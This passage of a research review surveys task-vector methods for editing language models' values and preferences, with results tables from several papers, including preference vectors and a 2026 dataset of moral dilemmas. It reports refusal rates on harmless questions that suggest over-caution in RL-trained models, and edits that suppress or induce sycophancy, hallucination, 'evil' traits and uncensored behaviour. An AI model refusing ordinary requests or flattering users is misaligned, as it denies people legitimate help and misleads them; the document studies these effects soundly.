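The method splits each vector by layer and computes the cosine similarity between the complex vector and the instruction vector in every layer. It treats layers with high similarity as mostly about following instructions and gives those layers of τ smaller weights than layers with low similarity. The simplest version ranks the L layers from most to least similar and assigns them the weights 1/L, 2/L and so on up to 1. Another version drops every layer above a fixed similarity and keeps the rest unchanged.

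The complex vector is the instruction vector plus the task vector, so a layer that the task training barely changed will score close to 1 on this measure, whatever its role in the model. For example, if the task vector is at right angles to the instruction vector and a fifth as long, the cosine is 0.98. A low score may therefore mean only that the task training changed that layer a lot.

Chen and colleagues tested addition by merging a mathematics model and a coding model into an instruction-tuned one. The table compares their method with plain task arithmetic. The mathematics score is accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. The code score is the share of HumanEval programming problems solved on the first attempt.

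| Model and scaling term | Maths, plain | Maths, layer-aware | Code, plain | Code, layer-aware |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B, λ = 0.5 | 83.5% | 84.6% | 64.6% | 65.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B, λ = 1.0 | 72.5% | 83.2% | 57.9% | 62.8% |
| Llama-3-8B, λ = 0.5 | 66.6% | 74.9% | 34.1% | 24.4% |

At λ = 0.5, Gemma gained about one point on each test, which for code means two more problems out of 164. Llama gained about eight points in mathematics but lost almost ten in code, which looks more like a trade between the two skills than a cleaner separation of either from instruction-following.

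The large gains at λ = 1.0 can be explained by smaller overall scaling. Weights that run evenly from 1/L to 1 average about one half, so the layer-aware method at λ = 1.0 applies roughly the same overall scaling as plain arithmetic at 0.5. It also scores about the same or slightly lower, with 83.2% against 83.5% for mathematics and 62.8% against 64.6% for code. By the same reasoning, the layer-aware method at 0.5 should be compared with plain arithmetic at about 0.25, but Chen and colleagues give no figures for that setting.

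Their subtraction experiment is better evidence and closer to the problem of removing a value stance. They took an "uncensored" version of Llama-3-8B, fine-tuned to refuse fewer harmful requests, and subtracted its task vector from five related models specialised in other languages. This time they dropped every layer with a similarity of 0.95 or more from the vector, which left about a tenth of the layers. GPT-4 rated the models' replies to harmful questions from 1 (safe) to 5. The edit lowered the harm scores more than subtracting the whole vector did, and scores on ordinary language tests stayed about the same. (The paper reports harm scores below 2 in every language, but also gives 2.57 for German.) Gentler scaling can't explain this result, since the edit leaves nine tenths of the layers unchanged. But the layers that changed most may just be the ones that matter, and that explanation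 doesn't depend on where instruction-following is stored.

### Task singular vectors

A layer is a coarse unit, because one weight matrix can do several things at once. The usual tool for taking a matrix apart is the singular value decomposition, which writes a weight change as a sum of simple pieces:

Δ = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each piece has an input direction v, an output direction u and a strength σ. When the layer's input points along v₁, the first piece adds σ₁ times u₁ to the output. The input directions are at right angles to one another, and so are the output directions.

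Gargiulo, Crisostomi and colleagues (2025), in *Task Singular Vectors*, applied this to the weight changes of CLIP models fine-tuned on image tasks. Keeping just the strongest 3% of the pieces in each layer reduced average accuracy over 20 tasks by only 1.5%. In his thesis, Crisostomi connects this low-rank structure to the account of task vectors as approximate gradients, since gradients also tend to have low rank.

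When several tasks' weight changes are added together, their singular vectors may overlap. Gargiulo and colleagues treat this overlap as the source of interference. They keep each task's strongest singular components, gather the output directions from all tasks, and replace them with the closest set of directions at right angles to one another. They do the same for the input directions, then rebuild the sum. With eight tasks merged into the largest CLIP model, average accuracy was 93.0%, compared with 84.9% for plain addition. With 20 tasks, it was 87.7%, compared with 74.0%.

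Agarwal and Choudhury credit this paper for the idea of separating directions before recombining them, though their method draws on it only loosely. Gargiulo and colleagues treat all tasks alike. Given two directions 60 degrees apart, their procedure turns each outwards by 15 degrees. A projection instead keeps one direction fixed and removes the overlap from the other, which makes sense only if one of the two is worth protecting. In that respect, the 2026 method is much closer to Extraction-before-Subtraction, which Agarwal and Choudhury don't cite.

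### Shared and unique subspaces

Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2025), in *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing*, use singular vectors to look for a general part explicitly. They define it by comparison with a pool of other fine-tuned models. Whatever all the models in the pool have changed counts as shared, and the rest of a task vector is unique to its task. For each layer, the procedure is:

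1. Take the output directions U of each model's weight change and form P = UUᵀ. Multiplying by P projects a vector onto the outputs that this weight change can affect.
2. Multiply the projections of all k models together: P₁P₂…P_k.
3. Find the eigenvectors of this product, which are the directions that it only shrinks or leaves alone. The eigenvalue is the factor by which it does so.
4. Treat the directions with an eigenvalue above 0.85 as the shared subspace. Project each weight change onto it to get the shared component, and subtract that to get the unique one.

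If one model's output changes lie only in the plane of x and y, and another's only in the plane of x and z, the product of their projections keeps x, with an eigenvalue of 1, and removes y and z, so x is the shared direction. Real subspaces never align this exactly, so the threshold is below 1. For two models, the eigenvalue is the squared cosine of the angle between matching directions, so a threshold of 0.85 allows directions up to about 23 degrees apart.

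The definition works only if the weight changes have low rank or are first reduced to their strongest components. A square weight change of full rank can affect every output direction, so its projection leaves every vector unchanged and can't be used to identify what is shared.

To remove toxicity, Damirchi and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text from the ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts collections. Their pool consisted of versions of the same model that other people had fine-tuned, including chat models and models trained on physics problems, clinical notes and questions about the Roman Empire. They then subtracted only the unique component of each toxic vector from the original model. In the table, MMLU is a broad test of general knowledge, and the last column averages it with tests of mathematics, reasoning and multilingual question answering. Cells with two figures show one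 for each toxic vector.

| Model | ToxiGen, toxicity | RealToxicityPrompts, toxicity | MMLU | Four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 79.1 | 51.4 | 41.7 | 35.9 |
| Minus the whole task vector | 73.1 | 17.3 | 37.8 | 31.5 |
| Minus the unique component | 32.1 | 5.9 | 39.5 / 39.7 | 34.2 / 34.7 |

Damirchi and colleagues describe the result on ToxiGen as 47% less toxicity, but the score fell by 47 points, which is 59% of the original. General knowledge dropped by about two points, roughly half as much as when they subtracted the whole vector. The drop in toxicity is far bigger than any in the LLaMA-7B experiments above. It is also closer to a reversal than the early GPT-2 result, because here the unedited model scored high for toxicity. Model Surgery, an earlier method that uses a model's activations to decide which weights to edit, came fairly close, with 39.9 on ToxiGen, 5.2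 on RealToxicityPrompts and an average of 34.9 on the general tests.

An experiment on CLIP partially tests whether the shared components are general. Damirchi and colleagues held out one of ten image datasets at a time and used task vectors from the other nine to improve accuracy on it, tuning the scaling terms on the held-out dataset's training images. Average accuracy was 46.7% for the original model, 58.3% with whole task vectors and 61.5% with only the shared components, so the shared components transferred to new tasks better than the whole vectors did. But the unique components alone reached 55.3%, so they still contained a good deal of transferable ability.

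The split also depends on the pool of models and the threshold. Removing toxicity lowered accuracy on the general tests most when the pool held only two chat models, and least when it held every available model. If the threshold is too high, general directions end up in the unique component and accuracy on the general tests falls sharply, but at 0.8 some of the toxicity counts as shared and stays in the model.

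### What counts as general, and how finely each method separates it

| Method | What counts as general | Where it makes the split |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction-before-Subtraction | What the expert and the anti-expert have in common | Every row of every edited matrix |
| Layer-Aware Task Arithmetic | The change from the raw model to the instruction-tuned one | Whole layers, with one weight each |
| Shared and unique subspaces | Output directions that every model in a pool has changed | A subspace of each weight matrix |
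| The 2026 method | The average of two models with opposite stances | The whole model, with one number |

Each of these definitions uses one or more other models for comparison and counts the overlap as general, without referring to what the weights actually do. The choice of comparison therefore decides what the edit will protect. Under Extraction-before-Subtraction, this protection can even depend on the order of the edits, because the first edit changes the expert that the second one uses for comparison. When Hu and colleagues removed both lying and toxicity from the Alpaca-GPT4 expert, 7% of responses were toxic with one order and 5% with the other.

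Some of these comparisons would work poorly for the honesty and justice models. A pool of models trained on physics and Roman history has no particular habit of replying with a single letter, so that habit would end up in the unique component, and subtracting that component would bring back the garbage responses. The difference between a raw and an instruction-tuned model usually reflects training in manners and values as well as instruction-following, so an edit that protects all of it may protect some of the preference it is supposed to reverse. An expert and an anti-expert that answer the same questions in the same format suit the problem much better.

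How finely to separate the two vectors is less clear. A single projection coefficient for the whole model depends on a dot product that sums the overlaps in all layers, and these can cancel. If a stance's task vector overlaps with the instruction vector by +1 in one layer and by −1 in another, the total is zero and the projection removes nothing, although the vectors overlap in both layers. This may matter in practice. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites a finding by Marczak and colleagues that task vectors with a small overall cosine can still overlap heavily in their strongest singular directions, where most of the interference occurs.

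A row-by-row split avoids the cancelling, but each row provides only a few thousand numbers for identifying what is general, so more of what the split removes may be accidental overlap. The three papers differ in both how they define general ability and how fine the split is, so their results can't show which difference matters more.

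## 2025 and 2026: preference directions from models trained on opposite labels

The three methods above estimate general ability to protect it. Another approach cancels it out by training two models from the same base on the same data, with the labels swapped for one of them, and subtracting one model's weights from the other's. The subtraction removes anything both models learned equally, such as how to format an answer.

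### Half the sum and half the difference

Let Δ⁺ and Δ⁻ be the task vectors of an opposed pair, for instance an honesty-first and a justice-first model. Define

s = ½(Δ⁺ + Δ⁻)

d = ½(Δ⁺ − Δ⁻)

Then Δ⁺ = s + d and Δ⁻ = s − d, where s is the weight change that both models share and d, the preference part, is the change that switches sign with the labels. The algebra of Extraction-before-Subtraction makes the same split, but for single rows instead of whole models. Subtracting the second model's weights from the first's gives 2d, because the base weights and s cancel.

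All of this is true of any two vectors, whatever they contain. The vector s includes any moral leaning that the dilemmas taught both models regardless of the labels, and d includes anything that correlates with the labels. For example, if the honest option were usually longer, one model would learn to pick long options and the other short ones, so d would contain a preference for length as well as for honesty.

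The same algebra connects this route to projection. Removing the part of Δ⁺ that lies along s leaves

Δ⁺ − (Δ⁺·s / s·s) s = d − (d·s / s·s) s

The projection leaves d minus its component along s. Since s·d = ¼(|Δ⁺|² − |Δ⁻|²), the two methods give the same vector exactly when the task vectors are equally long. If Δ⁺ = (4, 2) and Δ⁻ = (2, −2), which differ in length, then s = (3, 0) and d = (1, 2), but the projection leaves (0, 2).

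### Preference Vectors

Liang, Hsu and colleagues used such differences in *Adaptive Helpfulness-Harmlessness Alignment with Preference Vectors* (2025) to make models both helpful and harmless, two aims that conflict when a user asks for something dangerous. Their dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, has about 82,000 examples. For each one, people judged separately which of two answers was more helpful and which was more harmless.

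The experiments used three open models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. After general instruction training, each served as the base for four DPO models. One learned to prefer the more helpful answer, and another learned to prefer the less helpful one from the same data with the preferred and rejected answers swapped. The other two learned to prefer the more harmless and the less harmless answer in the same way.

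The preference vector for helpfulness is the difference between the first two models:

φ_helpful = θ_helpful⁺ − θ_helpful⁻

This equals 2d. With φ_harmless computed in the same way, the edited model is

θ = θ0 + η_helpful φ_helpful + η_harmless φ_harmless

The scaling coefficients η set the strength of each preference, and a user can change them without further training. Both were 1 in the main experiments.

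Liang and colleagues compared the result with four other methods. Reward Soup uses reinforcement learning to train one model per aim, then averages the models' weights. Safe-RLHF uses reinforcement learning to maximise helpfulness while limiting harm. BFPO and DPO-safe-first each train a single DPO model on a combination of both sets of labels. Each cell in the table gives a helpfulness score and then a harmlessness score, both from models trained on judgements from the same dataset. Higher scores are better.

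| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward Soup | 0.456 / 4.757 | 1.814 / 5.573 | −1.805 / 2.900 |
| Safe-RLHF | 0.936 / 5.041 | 1.577 / 5.444 | −3.688 / 1.692 |
| BFPO | 1.010 / −1.582 | 0.739 / −1.594 | 0.445 / −1.517 |
| DPO-safe-first | 0.893 / −0.168 | 0.718 / −0.445 | 0.381 / −0.472 |
| Preference Vectors | 1.385 / 3.585 | 2.003 / 3.250 | 1.342 / 2.465 |

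Preference Vectors had the highest helpfulness on every base model. On harmlessness, it did much better than the two DPO methods but clearly worse than reinforcement learning on both Llama models. On Llama-3.2-3B, it scored 1.385 on helpfulness against 0.936 for Safe-RLHF, but 3.585 on harmlessness against 5.041. When GPT-4o rated the answers out of ten, its lead in helpfulness over the next best method was only 0.07 to 0.16 points, and Reward Soup was the most harmless on all three models.

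Human volunteers saw a larger difference in helpfulness. Preference Vectors won 77.5% of their pairwise comparisons, with BFPO second at 52.3%. On harmlessness, Preference Vectors won 52.2%, behind Reward Soup's 58.6% and Safe-RLHF's 55.0%.

Some of the harmlessness of the models trained by reinforcement learning may come from excessive caution. GPT-4o scored each model's answers to 817 questions that gave no reason to refuse, from 0 (no refusal) to 1 (complete refusal). The averages for Llama-3.1-8B were 0.10 for Preference Vectors, 0.19 for Reward Soup, 0.21 for Safe-RLHF and about 0.07 for both BFPO and DPO-safe-first. Training took 4 hours for Preference Vectors, 31 for Reward Soup, 19 for Safe-RLHF and 1 each for BFPO and DPO-safe-first.

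Varying the coefficients on Llama-3.1-8B between −1 and 1 changed the helpfulness and harmlessness scores smoothly. Negative values made the model less helpful or less harmless, as intended. In a finer sweep up to 1.5, results peaked around 1, and the model kept its commonsense knowledge at moderate settings. A negative coefficient subtracts d and leaves s unchanged, which is what reversing a stance requires. But a low helpfulness score isn't enough to show that the preference reversed, since incoherent answers are unhelpful too. A low harmlessness score is better evidence, because incoherent answers are rarely harmful.

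Liang and colleagues added two more vectors to Llama-3.2-3B, one for emotionally supportive counselling and one for honesty about the limits of its knowledge. With all four vectors, the model scored above the base model on every aim. However, the counselling vector by itself lowered the honesty score from −1.17 to −1.86, below the base model's −1.58. A measure of interference based on task singular vectors rose from 0.41 with two vectors to 2.33 with four.

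### How closely the two models mirror each other

If swapping the labels exactly reversed the training, s would be zero and there would be nothing to cancel. In theory, DPO comes close to this. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, analyse DPO under the linear approximation. Each training pair then has a fixed feature vector

Φ = β(∇log π(y⁺|x) − ∇log π(y⁻|x))

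with the gradients taken at the base model. Training moves the weights along a weighted sum of these vectors, and pairs that the model has not yet learned get more weight.

The two models' task vectors therefore stay exact negatives of each other throughout training, with a cosine of −1. Swapping the labels turns every Φ into −Φ. All pairs start with the same weight, so the two models' first steps are equal and opposite. Both models have then made the same progress on every pair, so each pair again has the same weight in both models, and the next steps are also equal and opposite.

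Liang and colleagues measured cosines of about −0.6 to −0.7 on the Llamas and just under −0.5 on Mistral. For two equally long vectors with cosine c,

|s|² / |d|² = (1 + c) / (1 − c)

so s would be between 0.41 and 0.60 times as long as d. They conclude that the two models hold distinct information. That may be so, but s need not be information about helpfulness or harmlessness. It could come from departures from the linear approximation, or partly from weight decay, a training setting that shrinks both models' weights whatever the labels.

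To test whether the negative models matter, Liang and colleagues also added only the task vectors of the two positive models. On Llama-3.1-8B, this gave 1.454 for helpfulness and 1.265 for harmlessness, compared with 2.003 and 3.250 for the full preference vectors. The full vectors also did better on the other two base models, although the gain in helpfulness on Llama-3.2-3B was only 0.015.

The full edit both removes s and takes a longer step than the positive-only edit. For each aim, the positive-only edit adds s + d, while the full edit adds 2d, which is 1.7 to 1.85 times as long at these cosines (again assuming equal lengths). The better scores might come from the longer step rather than from removing s. Using a coefficient of 0.5 for the full edit, so that it adds only d, would make the comparison fairer.

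Preference vectors from DPO models were highly repeatable, with cosines of at least 0.998 between random seeds on both Llamas. They were much less repeatable when Liang and colleagues used PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm. On Llama-3.1-8B, the task vectors of individual PPO models were still similar across seeds, with cosines of 0.87 to 0.93, but the preference vectors had cosines of only 0.26 for helpfulness and 0.21 for harmlessness. Most of the changes that PPO made consistently across seeds were therefore in s, and subtraction removed them. The PPO-based vectors still scored higher than the DPO-based ones on both Llamas, but their average refusal score on ordinary questions was about 0.7.

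Supervised fine-tuning should leave more in s, half the sum of the pair, than DPO does. Sasaki and Sato found that over 90% of the entries in a typical DPO feature vector were close to zero, compared with 4% to 20% for supervised fine-tuning. They attribute this to words that the preferred and rejected answers share, whose gradients cancel. DPO thus already removes some of what subtracting an opposed model would remove. With single-letter answers, the gradients that cancel are those that train the model to answer with a letter at all. For a DPO pair, s may therefore contain little of the answer format, whereas for a supervised pair it should contain a lot.

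The same cancellation seems to make DPO vectors easier to combine. In GPT-2 Medium, the most active 1% of weights for helpfulness and for harmlessness overlapped by 11% under DPO and 49% under supervised fine-tuning. Merging the two DPO models also lowered performance on each task less than merging the two supervised models did. Sasaki and Sato report that DPO reduces interference by a factor of 11 to 35, but this figure is harder to interpret than the overlap because their measure depends on the length of the feature vectors, which includes the constant β.

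### Decorrelating values during training

Preference Vectors leaves interference between different values to chance. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Value Alignment for LLMs via Value Decorrelation and Extrapolation*, try to prevent it during training. (This is not the team behind *Why Steering Works*.) They use ordinary task vectors, each from a single DPO model, and train them one after another. The first value gets the standard DPO loss. Every later value i gets an extra penalty:

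loss = DPO loss + α Σ HSIC(Δ_i, Δ_j), summed over the earlier values j

HSIC, the Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion, measures statistical dependence, including dependence that isn't linear. The constant α sets the strength of the penalty.

The second stage, extrapolation, combines the vectors. Averaging requires the weights to add up to 1, which limits how far the merged model can move from the base. Xu and colleagues instead let each weight vary freely between 0 and 1, try many combinations on validation data, and keep the Pareto-optimal ones, meaning that no other combination is at least as good on every value and better on at least one.

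They tested the method on LLaMA2-7B with LoRA. The table shows what each stage contributed on Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogues, again scored by reward models.

| Version | Helpfulness | Harmlessness |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | −0.427 | −0.334 |
| Neither stage | −0.140 | 0.098 |
| Extrapolation only | 0.663 | 0.331 |
| Decorrelation only | 1.560 | 0.519 |
| Both | 1.660 | 0.606 |

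Decorrelation accounts for most of the improvement. A simpler penalty that only pushed the vectors towards right angles also helped, but generally less. This suggests that two values can interfere even when the cosine between their vectors is zero. Xu and colleagues also offer a proof that more independent vectors give better merged models, but it assumes most of its conclusion, because it takes for granted that the harmful component is smaller when the vectors are more independent.

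The method suits different values better than opposite stances. Two vectors that are exact negatives are completely dependent, so the penalty would discourage the opposition between them. It also does not separate instruction-following from preference. The first vector is trained without any penalty and can contain as much general ability as an ordinary task vector, so subtracting it could do the same damage.

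### Training-free task vectors

Perin, Boscaini and colleagues (2026), in *Training-Free Task Vectors for LLM Behavioral Control*, apply the idea of subtracting opposites to activations, then convert the result into a change of weights. They tested it on three traits: evil, hallucination (making things up) and sycophancy (flattering or agreeing with the user). The procedure is:

1. Ask the model 20 questions under instructions that bring out the trait, and again under instructions that suppress it. Another language model discards answers that are incoherent or don't fit the instructions.
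2. Average the activations over each set of answers, subtract one average from the other, and scale the difference to length 1. Call this direction a. Activity common to both sets cancels.
3. Decompose each chosen weight matrix W into its singular directions, with input directions vᵢ and strengths σᵢ. Let μ be the average input to W, and form q = Σ sign(μ·vᵢ) σᵢvᵢ.
4. Replace W by W + αaqᵀ, where α was between 0.03 and 0.05 in the main experiments.

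The new term turns any input h into (q·h)a, so it always pushes the output along a. The signs in q ensure that the average input μ is pushed towards the trait, because q·μ = Σ σᵢ|μ·vᵢ| can't be negative. The term aqᵀ has the same Frobenius norm as W, so α = 0.04 changes every edited matrix by 4% in that norm. Making α negative suppresses the trait.

Perin and colleagues compared this with two methods that need fine-tuning. One subtracts an ordinary task vector, obtained from a model trained to show the trait. The other is contrastive weight steering, introduced by Fierro and Roger in 2025, which subtracts the difference in weights between a model trained on answers that show the trait and one trained on answers that don't. The table gives trait scores out of 100 on prompts designed to bring out the trait, so lower is better. The last column gives accuracy on GSM8K, a school mathematics test,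 after contrastive weight steering; the unedited models scored 77.1 (Llama) and 78.5 (Qwen).

| Model and trait | No edit | Training-free | Task vector | Contrastive | Maths after contrastive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, evil | 95.4 | 0.5 | 8.6 | 1.6 | 77.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, hallucination | 97.5 | 1.9 | 26.0 | 3.3 | 0.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, sycophancy | 92.1 | 14.6 | 32.3 | 24.9 | 77.6 |
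| Qwen-2.5-7B, evil | 69.9 | 0.2 | 24.5 | 0.0 | 15.7 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, hallucination | 79.9 | 0.1 | 33.7 | 0.0 | 74.6 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, sycophancy | 64.7 | 3.1 | 10.5 | 5.8 | 80.4 |

The training-free edit suppressed the trait most in four of the six cases and came within 0.2 points of the best in the other two. Mathematics accuracy stayed within a point of the original or rose slightly, except when the edit suppressed hallucination in Qwen, where accuracy fell by 5.9 points. When Perin and colleagues added the direction to induce a trait, it induced hallucination and sycophancy more strongly than an ordinary task vector did on both models. It induced evil less strongly, raising Llama's score from 0 to 63, compared with 96 for the task vector.

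Subtracting the difference between opposed models suppressed every trait more than subtracting a one-sided task vector did, which supports the idea that the difference is more specific to the trait. But in two cases, subtracting the difference ruined the model's mathematical ability, so it can still contain, or interfere with, abilities unrelated to the trait. Unlike in a label swap, the opposed models in both contrastive methods learned from different answers, so the difference includes everything that distinguishes the two sets of answers. Perin and colleagues also trained the opposed models for fewer steps and then multiplied the difference by between 4 and 18, so the comparison with ordinary task vectors isn't controlled.

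The training-free method needs a model that can already behave in both ways when told to. Large instruction-tuned models can usually do this for traits such as evil or sycophancy. A small model that picks the first option regardless of the dilemma would provide few useful examples of either stance, and its average activations might differ very little between the two.

### The opposite stance has to exist first

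Subtracting a label-swapped model is a good way to adjust the strength of a preference or combine it with others, and it takes a moderate amount of training. Liang and colleagues needed four training runs for helpfulness and harmlessness. The method is much less useful for reversing a stance, because computing d for honesty over justice requires first training a justice-first model, which is the model the edit was supposed to produce.

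Agarwal and Choudhury avoid this by estimating the shared part from an opposed pair trained on other values.

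## 2026: a dataset of dilemmas and models trained to take a stance

Estimating the shared part from other values requires dilemmas about several pairs of values, so Agarwal and Choudhury built a dataset covering three pairs. Their paper appeared at the Pluralistic Alignment Workshop of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference in Seoul. Both also co-authored two earlier studies, which put the stance in the prompt instead of the weights.

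Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023), in *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, argued that developers shouldn't train a general-purpose model on any particular set of values, because its users and applications need different ones. Instead, whoever deploys the model should state an "ethical policy", a ranking of principles, and the model should reason from it. They tested this on four dilemmas. In one, a researcher who did most of the work on a paper must decide whether to give first authorship to a friend who fell ill and needs it for her PhD applications. They paired each dilemma with nine policies and their nine opposites, and tested every pairing with the three options ("should", "shouldn't" and "can't decide") in all six orders. GPT-4 gave the expected answer 93.3% of the time. GPT-3 did so 53.2% of the time, mostly because it gave the same answer whatever the policy.

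The researchers chose the expected answers themselves. Five human annotators agreed with these answers in only 45 to 51 of the 72 cases, so people often disagree about which action a policy favours, even when the policy is explicit.

In *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*, Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) repeated the test in six more languages. GPT-4's accuracy was 93.3% in English but 62.7% in Hindi. The researchers distinguished "bias", which is how often a model keeps its default answer when the policy requires the other one, from "confusion", which is how often it abandons its default when the policy supports it. A biased model may have a preference that the instruction can't override, while a confused one has probably misunderstood the dilemma or the policy.

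Training a stance into the weights seems to contradict the 2023 argument. The two positions are consistent only if developers can easily change the stance afterwards, which the 2026 method is meant to let them do.

### Making the dilemmas

The three values are honesty (A), justice in the sense of basic fairness (B), and respect for other people's autonomy (C). All three appear in several professional codes of ethics. Agarwal and Choudhury stopped at three because every pair needs its own dataset, and a fourth value would have doubled the number of pairs to six.

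Their default stances are honesty over justice, justice over autonomy, and autonomy over honesty. No single ranking of the three values satisfies all of these stances, but this causes no trouble in training because each model learns only one.

They listed 20 settings by hand, such as family, healthcare, the workplace and social media. For each setting and pair of values, they called GPT-4o ten times and asked for 20 dilemmas per call. This gave 4,000 dilemmas per pair, which they split into 3,200 for training, 400 for development and 400 for testing. They then used Google Translate to translate the dilemmas into Hindi, Arabic, Spanish and Chinese. To check the translations, native speakers inspected a small sample, and the researchers translated some back into English. The translations test whether a model works in another language, but they can't show how people in other cultures see these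 conflicts, because the stories stay the same.

In the homework dilemma described earlier, the honest option is to tell the parents and encourage "an honest discussion", so the option contains the word "honest". If many dilemmas are like this, a model could score well by matching words, without working out which action is honest.

### Label quality

When Agarwal and Choudhury checked random samples, they found options that didn't fit their assigned value and pairs of options with the labels swapped. They then had another model, Gemini 3 Flash, check every dilemma and correct it where necessary. It proposed edits to 4,055 of the 12,000, or about 34%.

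That figure is hard to interpret because it combines label corrections, rewording to sharpen the conflict, and minor formatting fixes, with no breakdown. The share of dilemmas with wrong labels could be anywhere from very small to a third. The paper also doesn't report how often Gemini's edits were right or how many errors it missed. The homework dilemma is labelled as autonomy but its story is about fairness, which suggests that Gemini missed some.

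The training results below show that few test labels are wrong at random. If 5% of them were, even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would score only about 95%, and the trained models scored 98% or more. These scores don't rule out systematic errors, because a model can learn them. In the homework story, for example, being fair to the sibling means being lenient. If GPT-4o often used "fair" in that way, a model trained to prefer justice would partly learn to prefer leniency, and its test score would not drop.

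In *RobotValues*, Han, Kim and Jo (2026) checked a similar dataset more thoroughly. They used five models from three families to write household scenarios for robots, so one model's tendencies are less likely to shape the whole set. They discarded faulty scenarios instead of repairing them, keeping 8,707 of 16,000. They also compared the automatic checks with judgements that two of them made jointly. The checks of the value labels had an F1 score of 0.98, where F1 combines false alarms and misses and a perfect checker scores 1. In a pilot, the checking model had rated scenarios from 1 to 5 and given a 4 or 5 in more than 85% of cases, so they switched to specific yes-or-no questions.

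### The gold set

To test the models on dilemmas written by people, Agarwal and Choudhury asked six peers to help write 20 for each pair of values, 60 in all. Two annotators then judged whether each dilemma was appropriate and correctly labelled, and said how confident they were. Dilemmas on which both agreed went into the gold set, and the researchers revised the others after discussion. The researchers also mixed in ten machine-written dilemmas per pair for comparison, but they don't report the results for these or how often the annotators disagreed.

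This procedure favours clear cases. The annotators in the 2023 study often disagreed with the expected answer, and dilemmas like those would have been revised until the disagreement went away. A high score on the gold set therefore means a model can handle new dilemmas whose labels people find fairly obvious. With 20 dilemmas per pair, each dilemma counts for five percentage points of the pair's score.

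### GPT-5-mini with and without a stance

Agarwal and Choudhury first tested GPT-5-mini, a smaller commercial model from OpenAI, at a low reasoning setting. They gave it the dilemmas without specifying a stance, then again with an instruction to always value one principle over the other.

Each cell below has three percentages. The first is how often the model chose the first-named value when the prompt contained no stance. The second is its accuracy when told to prioritise the first-named value, and the third is its accuracy when told to prioritise the other value.

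| Language | Honesty v. justice | Justice v. autonomy | Honesty v. autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 56.8 / 85.8 / 72.8 | 69.5 / 98.8 / 99.2 | 70.0 / 95.0 / 98.0 |
| Hindi | 64.5 / 61.8 / 57.0 | 73.5 / 95.5 / 88.2 | 72.8 / 90.2 / 75.0 |
| Spanish | 58.8 / 88.0 / 70.0 | 68.5 / 99.2 / 99.5 | 70.5 / 93.5 / 98.8 |
| Arabic | 60.5 / 79.8 / 72.2 | 67.5 / 99.5 / 99.8 | 72.0 / 92.5 / 94.2 |
| Chinese | 62.0 / 92.2 / 91.8 | 71.5 / 99.8 / 97.2 | 70.8 / 96.5 / 97.0 |

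With no stance, the model leaned towards honesty over justice, justice over autonomy and honesty over autonomy in every language. The ranking was consistent but loose, since the lower value still won in at least a quarter of the dilemmas. The true preferences may be somewhat stronger, because any position bias pulls these averages towards 50%. Showing each dilemma with its options in both orders would have settled whether they are. *GYROval* (2026) considers permuting the options the only workable remedy for models that return only text, and with two options it only doubles the number of prompts. The 2023 and 2024 studies did use every order.

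Instructions worked very well for two of the three pairs. When told in English to put autonomy above honesty, the model did so in 98% of dilemmas, compared with 30% by default. Agarwal and Choudhury conclude that a "purely instructional steer cannot overturn entrenched biases" in GPT-5-mini, but their results contradict this, except perhaps for honesty and justice.

That pair is the difficult one. Bad labels can't be the main reason, because the model scored about 92% under both stances on the Chinese translations of the same dilemmas. It seems to apply the instruction differently depending on the language, and it doesn't perform best in English.

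In Hindi, the instruction had little effect on this pair. The model chose honesty in 61.8% of dilemmas when told to prefer it and in 43.0% when told to prefer justice, a difference of 19 points, compared with 59 in English and 84 in Chinese. This small gap is much better evidence of confusion than the result Agarwal and Choudhury cite, which is that asking for honesty lowered its share from 64.5% to 61.8%. That drop is only about 11 dilemmas out of 400 and could easily be chance.

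Earlier work also found weak results in Hindi. GPT-4 scored low in 2024, and *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) describes consistently weaker signs of moral values in models' written reasoning in Hindi than in English or Chinese. Poor translation could also have contributed, but the Hindi dilemmas must have kept most of the relevant information, since small models trained on them learned to answer almost perfectly.

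### Prompted stances in other models

Newer results suggest that large models usually follow a stated stance. In *Probing the Structure and Dynamics of LLM Value Expression through Value Conflicts*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) gave ten models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, conflicts between values such as security and self-direction. The models argued as someone who favoured one side, as someone who favoured the other, or with no assigned role. GPT-4o scored how strongly each answer expressed each of ten values. In 93 of the 100 combinations of model and value, the score was highest for the role that favoured the value, lowest for the role that opposed it, and in between for the neutral prompt. These scores show that the answers shifted towards the assigned role, but not how often a model would pick the matching option in a forced choice.

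Prompts can also be more selective than edits to a model's activations. In *Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (2026), naming either Kantian or utilitarian ethics in the prompt raised that framework's score and lowered the other's in every model tested. Steering vectors built for either framework changed both scores in nearly the same way.

Smaller models do worse. *CORDA* (Singh, Williams and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models with 4 to 26 billion parameters on 90 dilemmas about harm, with and without a ranked list of moral rules. The share of cases a model got wrong both with and without the list ranged from 14.0% to 27.4%. Many of these failures may come from safety training. When told to minimise deaths, all ten models would divert a runaway trolley to save five people at the cost of one, but most refused to kill a patient whose organs could save five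 others. Dilemmas about homework are unlikely to trigger the same reluctance.

The robot planners that Han and colleagues tested, many of them with 2 to 8 billion parameters, hardly responded to instructions. When told to prioritise a value that their default choice already served, they chose a suitable action in 65% to 80% of cases. When the value conflicted with their default, they chose a suitable action in 13% to 25% of cases, about the same as random guessing. Recognising which value each action served helped them only a little.

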